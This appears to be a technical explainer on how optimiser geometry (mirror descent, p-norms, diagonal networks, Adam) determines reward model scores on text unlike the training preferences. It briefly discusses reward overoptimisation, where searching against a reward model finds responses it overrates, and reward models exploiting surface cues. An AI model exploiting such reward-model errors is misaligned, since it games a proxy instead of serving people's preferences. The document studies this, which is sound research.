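# Does the choice of optimiser change how a reward model scores text unlike its training data?

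## What is a reward model, and why do its training data leave its other scores open?

A reward model is a program that gives text a numerical score, which should be higher for text that people would like better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train reward models on human judgements and use the scores to improve the chatbots' responses. The reward model replaces human raters, who could never read everything a language model writes during its training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

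Raters compare a limited number of responses, but a reward model scores any text. Its scores for text unlike anything the raters saw must depend on something besides the ratings. One candidate is the optimiser, the rule used to adjust the model during training.

### From a language model to a score

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model, a neural network that predicts the next word or word fragment of a text. Just before it makes the prediction, the network has turned the text into a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them, known as the hidden representation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard conversion: the developer removes the layer that turns this list into word predictions and adds a linear layer with a single output. The linear layer multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the products. Razin,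 Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the result as

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

where x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the two together, u is the list of weights, and the angle brackets stand for multiplying and adding up.

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that a rater preferred and a response that the rater rejected. Raters find it easier to compare responses than to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two.

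To learn from such choices, developers need a formula that connects scores to preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual one from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, then

probability that y⁺ wins = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

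The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come close to 1 and large negative numbers come close to 0. The loss, meaning the penalty that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

Bradley-Terry loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild burn, and the model scores the preferred response at 2.0 and the rejected one at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were equal, the loss would be about 0.69, and if they were swapped, it would be 1.70. A gap of 5 in the right direction reduces the loss to 0.007, and the loss stays above zero for any finite gap.

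Each pair has a weight of 1 − σ(gap) in the gradient. This weight is 0.82 for the wrongly ordered pair, 0.5 for equal scores, 0.18 for the gap of 1.5 and less than 0.01 for the gap of 5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

### Only gaps within a prompt count

The loss contains the gap between two scores and nothing else about them. Take any reward model r and add a constant c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

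r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Adding the same constant to the scores of two responses to the same prompt doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels. In the burn example, scores of 102.0 and 100.5 produce exactly the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, and the developer could add a different constant for every other prompt without changing the total. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed to combine the scores of several reward models, and these arbitrary constants would have made a median or a minimum meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

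The constant has no effect when a developer chooses among responses to one prompt, but it can have a large effect when they filter a dataset that spans many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) demonstrated this in *Poolwise*. They took responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and kept the 30 percent with the highest reward model scores. Then they repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models in their main analysis.

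Three of those six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and they too did worse after the subtraction. Their prompt-level scores therefore held useful information. A loss that depends only on score differences within a prompt can't supply that information, so it must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the pretrained language model or the path that training took. This is a small example of a training procedure determining something that its loss does not.

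The constants mostly just complicate comparisons between reward models, because two models can give very different scores and still rank the responses to every prompt identically. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that they averaged zero over the starting language model's responses. It is more serious when models disagree about the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, and the training data leave many of those differences open as well.

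### Many models fit the same pairs

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. In each training step, the computer calculates the loss on a batch of pairs and finds each parameter's slope, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It then changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this many times is called gradient descent. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its slope. Adam and AdamW, two widely used optimisers, rescale each parameter's step using a running record of its past slopes.

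A model is overparameterised when it has enough free parameters that many different settings fit the training data perfectly. Zhao gives an example with only two parameters, which can be put in terms of text. Suppose a response's score is w₁a + w₂b, where a and b measure two of its features, and the training data consist of one response with a = 1 and b = 2 that should score exactly 1. (An exact target is simpler than a preference, but the point is the same.) Any weights (w₁, w₂) with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, including (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5).

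Take two new responses, one with a = 3 and b = 0, the other with a = 0 and b = 1. The first set of weights scores them 0.6 and 0.4, and the second scores them 0 and 0.5. The two models agree completely on the training data but rank the new responses in opposite orders.

Real reward models have much more room for this because they have many parameters for each training pair. *OR Else* (2026) uses a small reward model and trains only its top layers, but that still leaves about one million trainable parameters for 8,000 preference pairs, or roughly 130 per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a collection of 40 million pairs and reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which is 15 to 200 parameters per pair in the collection.

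These ratios are only a rough guide. According to the textbook, the most common practice is to go through the data just once to avoid overfitting, so training may well stop before the model fits the data perfectly. The ambiguity would remain, because many settings of the parameters can have the same imperfect loss.

The surplus of parameters means that many different rules could explain the raters' choices. Zhao describes a pair of answers to a medical question: the preferred one is more cautious and admits uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, and a rule that favours longer answers would also explain the label. More pairs would rule out some explanations, but only if the features in question did not always occur together. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) concerns a reward model that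 learned to exploit surface cues that predicted the preferred response in its training data. Nothing in those data penalises such a rule, which fails only on text where the cue does not accompany quality.

*ResponseRank* (2025) summarises a classical result on when comparisons determine scores. For a fixed list of items, the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the data are unique, up to a constant added to all of them, if the comparisons connect the items strongly enough. In a sports league, for example, a chain of wins would have to lead from any team to any other. In preference data for language models, each response is typically unique, so responses are linked only by the features they share in the network's representation. Scores can therefore be meaningfully compared only between responses or features that similar training comparisons connect.

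Razin and colleagues provide direct evidence that a reward model's scores on unfamiliar text depend on more than its training data. They trained two types of reward model from the same language models, on the same preferences and with the same loss. One type computed its score with a linear layer, as above, and the other from the probability that the language model gave to the response. The second type was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into another language. The experiment varied a modest design choice, how the model computes its score, but did not vary the optimiser.

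### Why unfamiliar text matters

None of this would matter much if developers applied reward models only to text like their training data. They rarely do. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection: the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The other main method is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

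objective = average score − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both search for high-scoring responses, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates. The harder they search, the further they move from ordinary responses. The divergence is at most about 1.8 for best-of-16 selection and about 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from a language model that earlier steps have changed.

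Gao and colleagues measured what happens as the search intensifies. Human ratings at that scale would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models, and the researchers then searched for responses that the smaller models scored highly. At first the large model's score for the selected responses rose as well. Later it fell, while the small model's own score kept going up. For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score follows

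R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and after that, more searching makes the responses worse. The experiment establishes that a reward model's errors grow on the text that a search finds. It does not identify what caused those particular errors, and an artificial judge may differ from people.

More data help, but so slowly that developers are unlikely to solve the problem by collecting more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that when the amount of data limits progress, the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises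 the achievable improvement by only about a quarter.

Standard tests can also miss this. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best models agree with human or other annotated labels 94 and 84 percent of the time on two popular benchmarks, but it still finds reward models giving different scores to equally good responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the current language model writes. If that text differs substantially from the benchmark's, the measured accuracy may be misleading, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Reward models can do well on familiar text and still disagree widely elsewhere, as Eisenstein and colleagues observed among 25 reward models trained on the same preferences.

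### Where the optimiser comes in

Inputs unlike the training data are out-of-distribution, and the scores a trained model gives them are its extrapolation. Because the training pairs do not determine these scores, the scores may depend on how training reaches a solution. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the pairs, even though no term in the loss favours it.

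One can work out the implicit bias in Zhao's two-parameter example by hand. The only training example has features (1, 2), so each step of gradient descent changes the second weight by twice as much as the first. If both weights start at zero, the second therefore stays twice the first until they fit the data at (0.2, 0.4). If gradient descent instead runs on the square roots of the weights, from very small starting values, training ends close to (0, 0.5). The data and the loss are the same in both runs, but the two results rank the new responses from the earlier example in opposite orders.

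The open question is whether anything similar happens in reward models built on large language models. If a developer changes only the optimiser and keeps the data, architecture and loss fixed, do the scores on out-of-distribution text change in a way that theory can predict? The clearest theory concerns mirror descent, a family of optimisers that includes gradient descent as a special case. In work on language models, "mirror descent" often means a way of updating the policy, which is the language model being trained by reinforcement learning, as in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Here it always means a way of adjusting the reward model's parameters.

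## What does mirror descent do differently from gradient descent, and which fit does each choose?

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights a short distance, measured in a straight line. Mirror descent, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin introduced in 1983, lets the developer choose a different measure of distance. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, this choice and the starting point determine which perfect fit the optimiser reaches.

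### The update rule

Write w for the list of weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes, and η for the step size. Each step of gradient descent solves a small problem of its own:

w_next = the w that minimises η⟨∇L(w_now), w⟩ + ½‖w − w_now‖²

The first term falls as w moves against the gradient, and the second grows with the squared distance from the current weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the gradient descent rule w_next = w_now − η∇L(w_now).

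Mirror descent keeps the first term and replaces the second. The developer picks a convex function ψ, the potential, and measures how far w is from v with the Bregman divergence:

D(w, v) = ψ(w) − ψ(v) − ⟨∇ψ(v), w − v⟩

For a single weight, the divergence D(w, v) is the height at w of the curve ψ above its tangent at v. It is zero when w equals v and positive otherwise, but it isn't a true distance, because swapping w and v can change its value. If ψ(w) = |w|³/3, for instance, D(2, 1) is 4/3 and D(1, 2) is 5/3. If ψ is half the squared length of w, the divergence is half the squared straight-line distance and mirror descent becomes gradient descent.

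Setting the derivative to zero again gives the general update:

∇ψ(w_next) = ∇ψ(w_now) − η∇L(w_now)

Mirror descent converts the weights into a second list of numbers, ∇ψ(w), called the dual variables. It applies the ordinary gradient step to these and converts the result back into weights.

One family of potentials is convenient for examples. Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent*, studied p-GD, whose potential is

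ψ(w) = (|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + …) / p, with p > 1

The dual variable of a weight is then its absolute value raised to the power p − 1, with the same sign as the weight. This conversion depends only on that weight, so p-GD can update each weight separately, which makes it practical for large networks.

For the same slope, a weight of size |w| moves by an amount proportional to |w|^(2−p), so the value of p controls which weights move most. At p = 2, which is gradient descent, a weight's size doesn't affect how far it moves. When p is below 2, large weights move further than small ones and tend to get further ahead. When p is above 2, small weights move further and tend to catch up.

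### One training example, three fits

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the only training input is (1, 2), its target is 1, and both weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (score − 1) × (1, 2).

At the start, the score is zero and the gradient is −(1, 2) for every p, so a step of size 0.1 moves the dual variables to (0.1, 0.2). The runs differ only in how they convert the dual variables back into weights.

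| p | Weights after one step | Final weights | Final score of (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (0.010, 0.040) | (0.111, 0.444) | −0.22 |
| 2 | (0.100, 0.200) | (0.200, 0.400) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.316, 0.447) | (0.261, 0.369) | +0.15 |

Later gradients vary in size but are always multiples of (1, 2), so the second dual variable stays twice the first. Converting back, the second weight is 2^(1/(p−1)) times the first: four times for p = 1.5, twice for p = 2 and about 1.41 times for p = 3. Only one pair of weights has that ratio and also satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and training ends there. (The run with p = 3 overshoots in its first step, to a score of 1.21, and then comes back.)

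All three models score the training input at exactly 1. Their scores for the new input (2, −1) differ, and even the sign depends on p. As p approaches 1, the final weights approach (0, 0.5) and the score approaches −0.5. As p grows without limit, the weights approach (0.333, 0.333) and the score approaches +0.33.

A developer would notice the difference in how the reward model ranks responses. Of the previous section's two new responses, with features (3, 0) and (0, 1), the model trained with gradient descent scores the first higher. Mirror descent with p = 1.5 gives them scores of 0.33 and 0.44, so the second ranks higher. The ranking switches at a p of about 1.63, even though the data, loss, model and starting point stay the same.

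### Why training ends at the closest fit

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved the general result in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. If a linear model has enough weights to fit its training data exactly in many ways, and mirror descent brings the loss to zero, then mirror descent ends at the exact fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from the starting weights.

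The proof is short. Let w₀ be the starting weights, w* the final ones and x₁, …, x_N the training inputs. The model's score for input xₙ is ⟨w, xₙ⟩, so the gradient of that example's loss is always some number times xₙ. Every step therefore changes the dual variables by a combination of training inputs, and at the end

∇ψ(w*) − ∇ψ(w₀) = c₁x₁ + … + c_N x_N

for some numbers c₁, …, c_N. Now take any other interpolating solution w. It gives each training input the same score as w* does, so ⟨w − w*, xₙ⟩ = 0 for every n. Writing out the definitions of the divergences shows that

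D(w, w₀) = D(w, w*) + D(w*, w₀) + ⟨∇ψ(w*) − ∇ψ(w₀), w − w*⟩

The last term is zero, because its left half is a combination of training inputs and its right half has zero inner product with each of them. Since D(w, w*) is positive, w is further from the start than w* is. For gradient descent, this is Pythagoras's theorem, because the path from the start to w* meets the set of perfect fits at a right angle.

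Sun and colleagues also describe an argument by Navid Azizan and Babak Hassibi. A small enough step of mirror descent never increases the divergence between any interpolating solution and the current weights. In a linear model, each step reduces this divergence by the same amount for every interpolating solution, so the solution nearest the initial weights is also nearest the final weights.

For p-GD started at zero, the divergence from the start is ψ(w), so training picks the fit with the smallest sum of p-th powers. In the example with p = 1.5, the potential is lowest at p-GD's own solution, at 0.222, compared with 0.228 at gradient descent's solution and 0.239 at the solution for p = 3.

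The final weights don't depend on the step size or on how the developer batches the training examples. They also don't depend on the exact loss, as long as the loss is smallest when the score equals a finite target. Squared error meets this condition, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't, because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows. The next section covers that case.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches zero loss, which a badly chosen step size can prevent. Gunasekar and colleagues further assumed a strongly convex potential, one whose curvature never drops below some positive number. This rules out p-GD for every p except 2. For example, the potential for p = 3 has no curvature at zero, and the curvature for p = 1.5 approaches zero as weights grow. But the argument above doesn't use that assumption, and Sun and colleagues state the result for any strictly convex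 potential.

### Which new inputs the choice affects

Two inputs are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1). Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so if a new input is orthogonal to all of them, its score stays at its starting value. That is why the score of (2, −1) is exactly zero for p = 2. If the weights had started at (1, 1), its score would have been 1 both before and after training.

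Under any other potential, the dual variables follow this rule, but the weights don't have to. For p = 3, the dual variables are the squares of the weights, so 2w₁² − w₂² stays at zero during training. The score, 2w₁ − w₂, is not fixed in this way and moves to 0.15.

Most new inputs are neither orthogonal to the training inputs nor combinations of them. One can split such an input into two parts, for example

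(3, 0) = 0.6 × (1, 2) + 1.2 × (2, −1)

Every perfect fit gives the same score to the part that lies along the training data, which here is 0.6. The optimiser's geometry affects only the score of the orthogonal part. The orthogonal part adds 1.2 times the scores in the table, so the total is 0.33, 0.60 or 0.78, depending on the fit. Doubling the orthogonal part would double the differences between these totals.

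In this sense, the optimiser matters more as inputs become less like the training data, except when the difference is a feature the model has never encountered. Suppose a third feature is zero in every training input. The slope of the loss with respect to that feature's weight is then always zero, so the weight keeps its starting value under p-GD for every p. Changing p does affect how the model treats new combinations of familiar features, such as an input with more of one and less of another than any training input had.

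### Where the theorem breaks

Many methods that resemble mirror descent leave the path that the proof relies on. Gunasekar and colleagues demonstrated two such failures on the same training example with another standard potential, the entropy potential ψ(w) = Σ(wᵢ ln wᵢ − wᵢ). This potential requires positive weights, and its dual variables are the logarithms of the weights. Starting from (1, 1), where both logarithms are zero, mirror descent ends at (0.5, 0.25) and gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2).

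Optimisers often use momentum, which means that each step also repeats a fraction of the previous step's movement. The theorem still holds if the developer starts from the potential's lowest point and applies momentum to the dual variables. If the developer applies it to the weights instead, the theorem fails for most potentials. Suppose the first step takes the weights from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.64), and momentum then pushes them on by half as much again, to (0.7, 0.46). The push changes the ratio of the weights' logarithms, which was 1 to 2. Even if the developer then switches momentum off, training ends at about (0.511, 0.245) instead of (0.5, 0.25). Gradient descent avoids this problem, at least when it starts from zero, because its dual variables are the weights.

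Natural gradient descent divides the gradient by the curvature of the potential at the current weights. It follows the same path as mirror descent only when the steps are infinitely small. At (1, 1) the entropy potential has a curvature of 1 in both directions, so the first step is the same as gradient descent's. With a step size of 0.2, that step reaches (0.6, 0.2), which fits the data perfectly, and training stops. The developer therefore gets gradient descent's solution despite having chosen the entropy potential.

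Steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of given size, where a chosen norm measures the size. It does not always end at the fit closest to the start in that norm. It does with a single training example and a start at zero, because the gradient always lies along the same line. Gunasekar and colleagues tried two examples, (1, 1, 1) with target 1 and (1, 2, 0) with target 10, and a norm built from powers of 4/3. They found that the final weights depended on the step size and were not the closest fit even in the limit of infinitely small steps. Sun and colleagues point out that half the square of a norm is in general not a Bregman divergence, so the proof for mirror descent does not apply.

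Adam isn't mirror descent with a fixed potential either. In the example, the second weight's slope is always twice the first's, but Adam rescales each step in a way that cancels the factor of two. If both weights start at zero, they move together and end at (0.333, 0.333), apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, and the score of (2, −1) is +0.33. With more training examples, the ratios between slopes change during training and the cancellation is no longer so simple. For AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, Gunasekar and colleagues did not expect that the endpoint under squared loss could be described without including the step size.

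The optimiser still matters in these exceptions, but its effect is harder to predict because it depends on details, such as the step size, that don't matter where the theorem holds.

### Changing the geometry without changing the optimiser

A developer can also get the effect of mirror descent by running plain gradient descent on a model written in a different way. Suppose each weight is the square of an adjustable parameter, w = u². With infinitely small steps, gradient descent changes u at the rate −2u × (slope of the loss in w). By the chain rule, w then changes at the rate

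dw/dt = −4w × (slope of the loss in w)

Mirror descent with infinitely small steps, called mirror flow, changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss divided by the curvature of the potential. It matches gradient descent on the square roots of the weights, also with infinitely small steps, if the curvature at weight w is 1/(4w), a quarter of the entropy potential's curvature. This is why gradient descent on the square roots ended close to (0, 0.5) in the previous section.

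Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out a version that also allows negative weights. Their model is a two-layer diagonal linear network, a toy neural network in which each input feature has its own separate connections to the output. Its effective weights are

wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the parameters that gradient descent adjusts. All of them start at the same value α, so every effective weight starts at zero. The network can compute exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model. If training reaches zero error, however, it ends at the fit that minimises

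Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z the function q is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| ln|z|. When α is large, the ratios wᵢ/α² are small and training picks nearly the same fit as gradient descent on the weights themselves. When α is tiny, the potential comes close to a multiple of the sum of absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + …, known as the ℓ1 norm. Minimising this norm favours sparse fits, in which many weights are zero. Applying the formula to the running example gives:

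| Starting value α | Final effective weights | Final score of (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | −0.33 |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | −0.48 |

The starting value does much the same job here as p did earlier, although the optimiser is gradient descent in every row. (Large starting values are one way into the kernel regime, in which a network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Great width is another, and a later section covers it.)

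Which fit is better depends on the problem. Woodworth and colleagues considered data in which only a few of many features affect the target. The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm then predicts well from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the total number of features. The fit that gradient descent finds when it starts from large weights needs about as many examples as there are features. If most features matter a little, the ℓ1 fit has no such advantage.

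The sparse limit is also hard to reach with two layers. The starting value may have to be exponentially small, and training from such a start is slow because the loss is almost flat near zero. With three or more layers, where the effective weights are aᵢ^D − bᵢ^D for depth D, a moderately small start is enough. As with two layers, the fit approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm as the starting value shrinks, and the one with the smallest Euclidean length as it grows.

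That result for deeper networks assumes that all parameters start at the same value. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, removed the assumption and found a different answer. From vanishingly small but unequal starts, a diagonal network with three or more layers minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm:

t₁|w₁| + t₂|w₂| + …

The numbers t₁, t₂, … depend on the relative sizes of the starting parameters, and each can take a different value depending on whether its weight is positive or negative. In Woodworth and colleagues' two-layer network, by contrast, the relative sizes stop mattering as the starting parameters shrink.

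Zhao and colleagues explain their result by how soon each feature grows large. While all parameters are tiny, each feature grows at a speed set by how strongly it correlates with the target, and whichever reaches an ordinary size soonest fits the data. In the running example, the second feature grows twice as fast as the first. With three layers, the time a feature needs is also inversely proportional to the size of its starting parameters. If the second feature's parameters start at a third of the size of the first's, it needs 1.5 times as long, so the first feature fits the data and training ends at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0.5). The score of (2, −1) changes from −0.5 to 2. With two layers, growth is exponential, so the smaller start adds only a fixed delay, which becomes negligible relative to the total time as all the starting parameters shrink.

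In these deeper networks, the relative sizes of the initial parameters can change the scores of unfamiliar inputs as much as p did in the earlier table, so any experiment comparing optimisers has to hold those relative sizes fixed.

All of these results concern infinitely small steps, but actual training uses finite ones. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) showed in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* that gradient descent with finite steps on a diagonal network of any depth follows mirror descent on the effective weights, plus a small error at each step proportional to the square of the step size. These errors add up to a slight shift in the starting point, so training ends at the interpolating solution closest, in Bregman divergence, to the shifted start. Their bound on the shift, measured in dual variables, is proportional to the largest step size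 and grows with the fourth power of the number of layers. Earlier work on deep networks of this kind needed exponentially small steps to get a useful guarantee. They also extended the analysis to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. For these networks, mirror flow theory is therefore a reasonable guide to training with realistic step sizes.

### How far the correspondence extends

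Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, asked which rewritten models behave like mirror flow. Their main condition is that the parametrisation commutes. Roughly, adjusting the parameters to change one effective weight and then another must give the same result as making those changes in the opposite order. Diagonal networks meet this condition because no two effective weights share a parameter. Under some technical conditions, gradient flow on a commuting model is exactly mirror flow on the effective weights, with a potential that depends only on the parametrisation and the starting point, not on the data or the loss.

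Li and colleagues also proved the converse, that every mirror flow follows the same path as gradient flow on some reparametrised model. In this setting, choosing an optimiser and choosing a parametrisation are two ways of doing the same thing. Someone who trains two differently built models with gradient descent may in effect be comparing two potentials.

The correspondence fails for matrix factorisation, where the effective weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices. Entries of the product share parameters, so the order of adjustments affects the result. Li and colleagues proved that for the symmetric version, a matrix times its own transpose, no potential reproduces gradient flow from every starting point and for every sequence of losses. The layers of a language model multiply by full matrices, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent on one to have a potential either.

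## What do optimisers choose under the loss that reward models are trained with?

The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair of responses keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, whereas squared error has a finite target. If a linear reward model can order all its training pairs correctly, its weights therefore grow for as long as training continues, and only their direction settles. The optimiser's geometry still determines that direction. But if the raters contradict one another, the loss can have a single lowest point, and every optimiser that reaches it produces the same reward model.

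### Rewards as classification

Suppose a developer keeps the language model fixed and trains only the linear layer that computes the score. Write w for that layer's weights, and subtract the rejected response's features from those of the preferred response:

z = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)

The gap between the two scores is then ⟨w, z⟩, and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−⟨w, z⟩))

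This is logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, with feature differences as the inputs. Results about logistic regression therefore apply directly to linear reward models. Classifiers usually add a constant to every score, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that training this constant as an extra weight changes the solution that training approaches. Reward models avoid this complication because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

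The training pairs are separable if some weights give every pair a positive gap. Such weights always exist when the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs. Doubling weights that separate the pairs doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

The model's ranking of responses depends on the direction of its weights, not their size. The margin of a direction is the smallest gap it gives any training pair when the weights have size 1, and the max-margin direction is the one with the largest margin. Equivalently, it is the direction of the smallest weights that give every pair a gap of at least 1. The max-margin direction depends on how one measures the size of the weights, and the relevant measure depends on the optimiser.

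### The directions that gradient descent and mirror descent approach

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin direction for ordinary Euclidean length. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than ln ln t. The theorem holds from any starting point, provided that the step size is fixed and below a limit set by the data. Momentum did not change the direction in their experiments, and neither did random batches.

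Sun and colleagues extended the result to mirror descent with homogeneous potentials. A potential is homogeneous if multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the potential by |c|^β for some fixed β, and the result requires β > 1. On separable data, with small enough steps, mirror descent approaches the max-margin direction in the norm defined by its potential. For p-GD, whose potential is homogeneous with β = p, this is the p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights.

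A pair's weight in the gradient, 1 − σ(gap), is close to e^(−gap) when the gap is large, so the pairs with the smallest gaps dominate the gradient as the gaps grow. The dual variables then change almost entirely by positive multiples of these pairs' differences. The sum of these changes grows without limit, so the starting point becomes negligible. In the limit, the dual variables are a positive combination of these pairs' differences, which is the condition for minimising the potential while keeping every gap at or above 1.

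In the running example, the training data is a single preference pair whose difference is (1, 2), and both weights start at zero. The gradient is again always a multiple of (1, 2), so for each p the weights keep the same ratio as under squared error. The table gives the predicted gap for a new pair with difference (2, −1) at three stages of training.

| p | Training gap of 1 | Training gap of 5 | Training gap of 10 |
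|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.22 | −1.11 | −2.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.15 | +0.77 | +1.53 |

The preferred response still depends on p, but the preference now grows stronger with training. When the training gap is 10, the model with p = 1.5 assigns the first response in the new pair a 10 percent chance of being preferred, and the model with p = 3 assigns it 82 percent.

This growth can mislead a developer who monitors the loss on held-out data. Soudry and colleagues showed that if the max-margin direction orders even one held-out pair wrongly, the held-out loss eventually rises with the logarithm of training time. The loss can rise even as the model makes fewer mistakes, because the model becomes more confident about those that remain. The same pattern appeared in an image classifier they trained. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, its error rate on held-out images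 fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

Under the reward-model loss, an optimiser's geometry can matter even when the model has no more weights than it needs to fit the examples. Under squared error, it mattered only when the model had extra weights. If we add a second training pair with difference (2, 3), all three directions in the example give it a larger gap than the first pair. The second pair therefore doesn't affect the limit, and the three optimisers still approach three different directions. With squared error and a target of 1 for both pairs, the only exact fit would be (−1, 1), so every optimiser that fitted the data would end there.

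The easy pair raises gradient descent's predicted gap for (2, −1) to about 0.2 before its influence fades, and the gap stays there. The limiting direction alone would give a gap of zero.

These results depend on the loss having an exponential tail, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. The hinge loss, another common choice for classifiers, is zero once the gap reaches 1. In a three-weight example from Sun and colleagues, gradient descent on the hinge loss ends at (1, 2, 1) with a step size of 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with a step size of 3.

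### Potentials that change shape

A potential that isn't homogeneous can resemble one norm near zero and a different one far away. Since the weights grow without limit, the potential's shape far from zero determines their final direction. Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024) formalise this for mirror flow in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*. They rescale the potential's level sets to a common size and find the shape these approach as the original sets grow. That shape defines a norm, or something close to one, and mirror flow approaches the max-margin direction for it if that direction is unique.

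The limiting norm is the largest absolute weight for a potential made of hyperbolic cosines, cosh(w₁) + cosh(w₂) + …, and the ℓ1 norm for the hyperbolic entropy, the potential behind the previous section's two-layer diagonal networks. The starting value α of those networks determined the fit under squared error. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, α does not affect the final direction, but it controls how soon the change of shape begins.

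With α = 1, for example, the diagonal network at first behaves almost exactly like gradient descent on the weights. The new pair (2, −1) has a gap of −0.002 when the training gap is 1, −0.19 when it is 5 and −0.94 when it is 10. In size, these are 0.2, 4 and 9 percent of the training gap, and the share rises toward 50 percent as training continues. The mixture of the two geometries that a developer gets therefore depends on when they stop training.

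Pesme and colleagues do not give a rate of convergence, and their theorem excludes some important potentials, including the entropy potential, which requires positive weights, and those of diagonal networks with more than two layers. Training those deeper networks can approach a different direction from the one the ℓ1 norm would give, even though the shape of their potentials far from zero suggests that norm.

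### How slowly the direction settles

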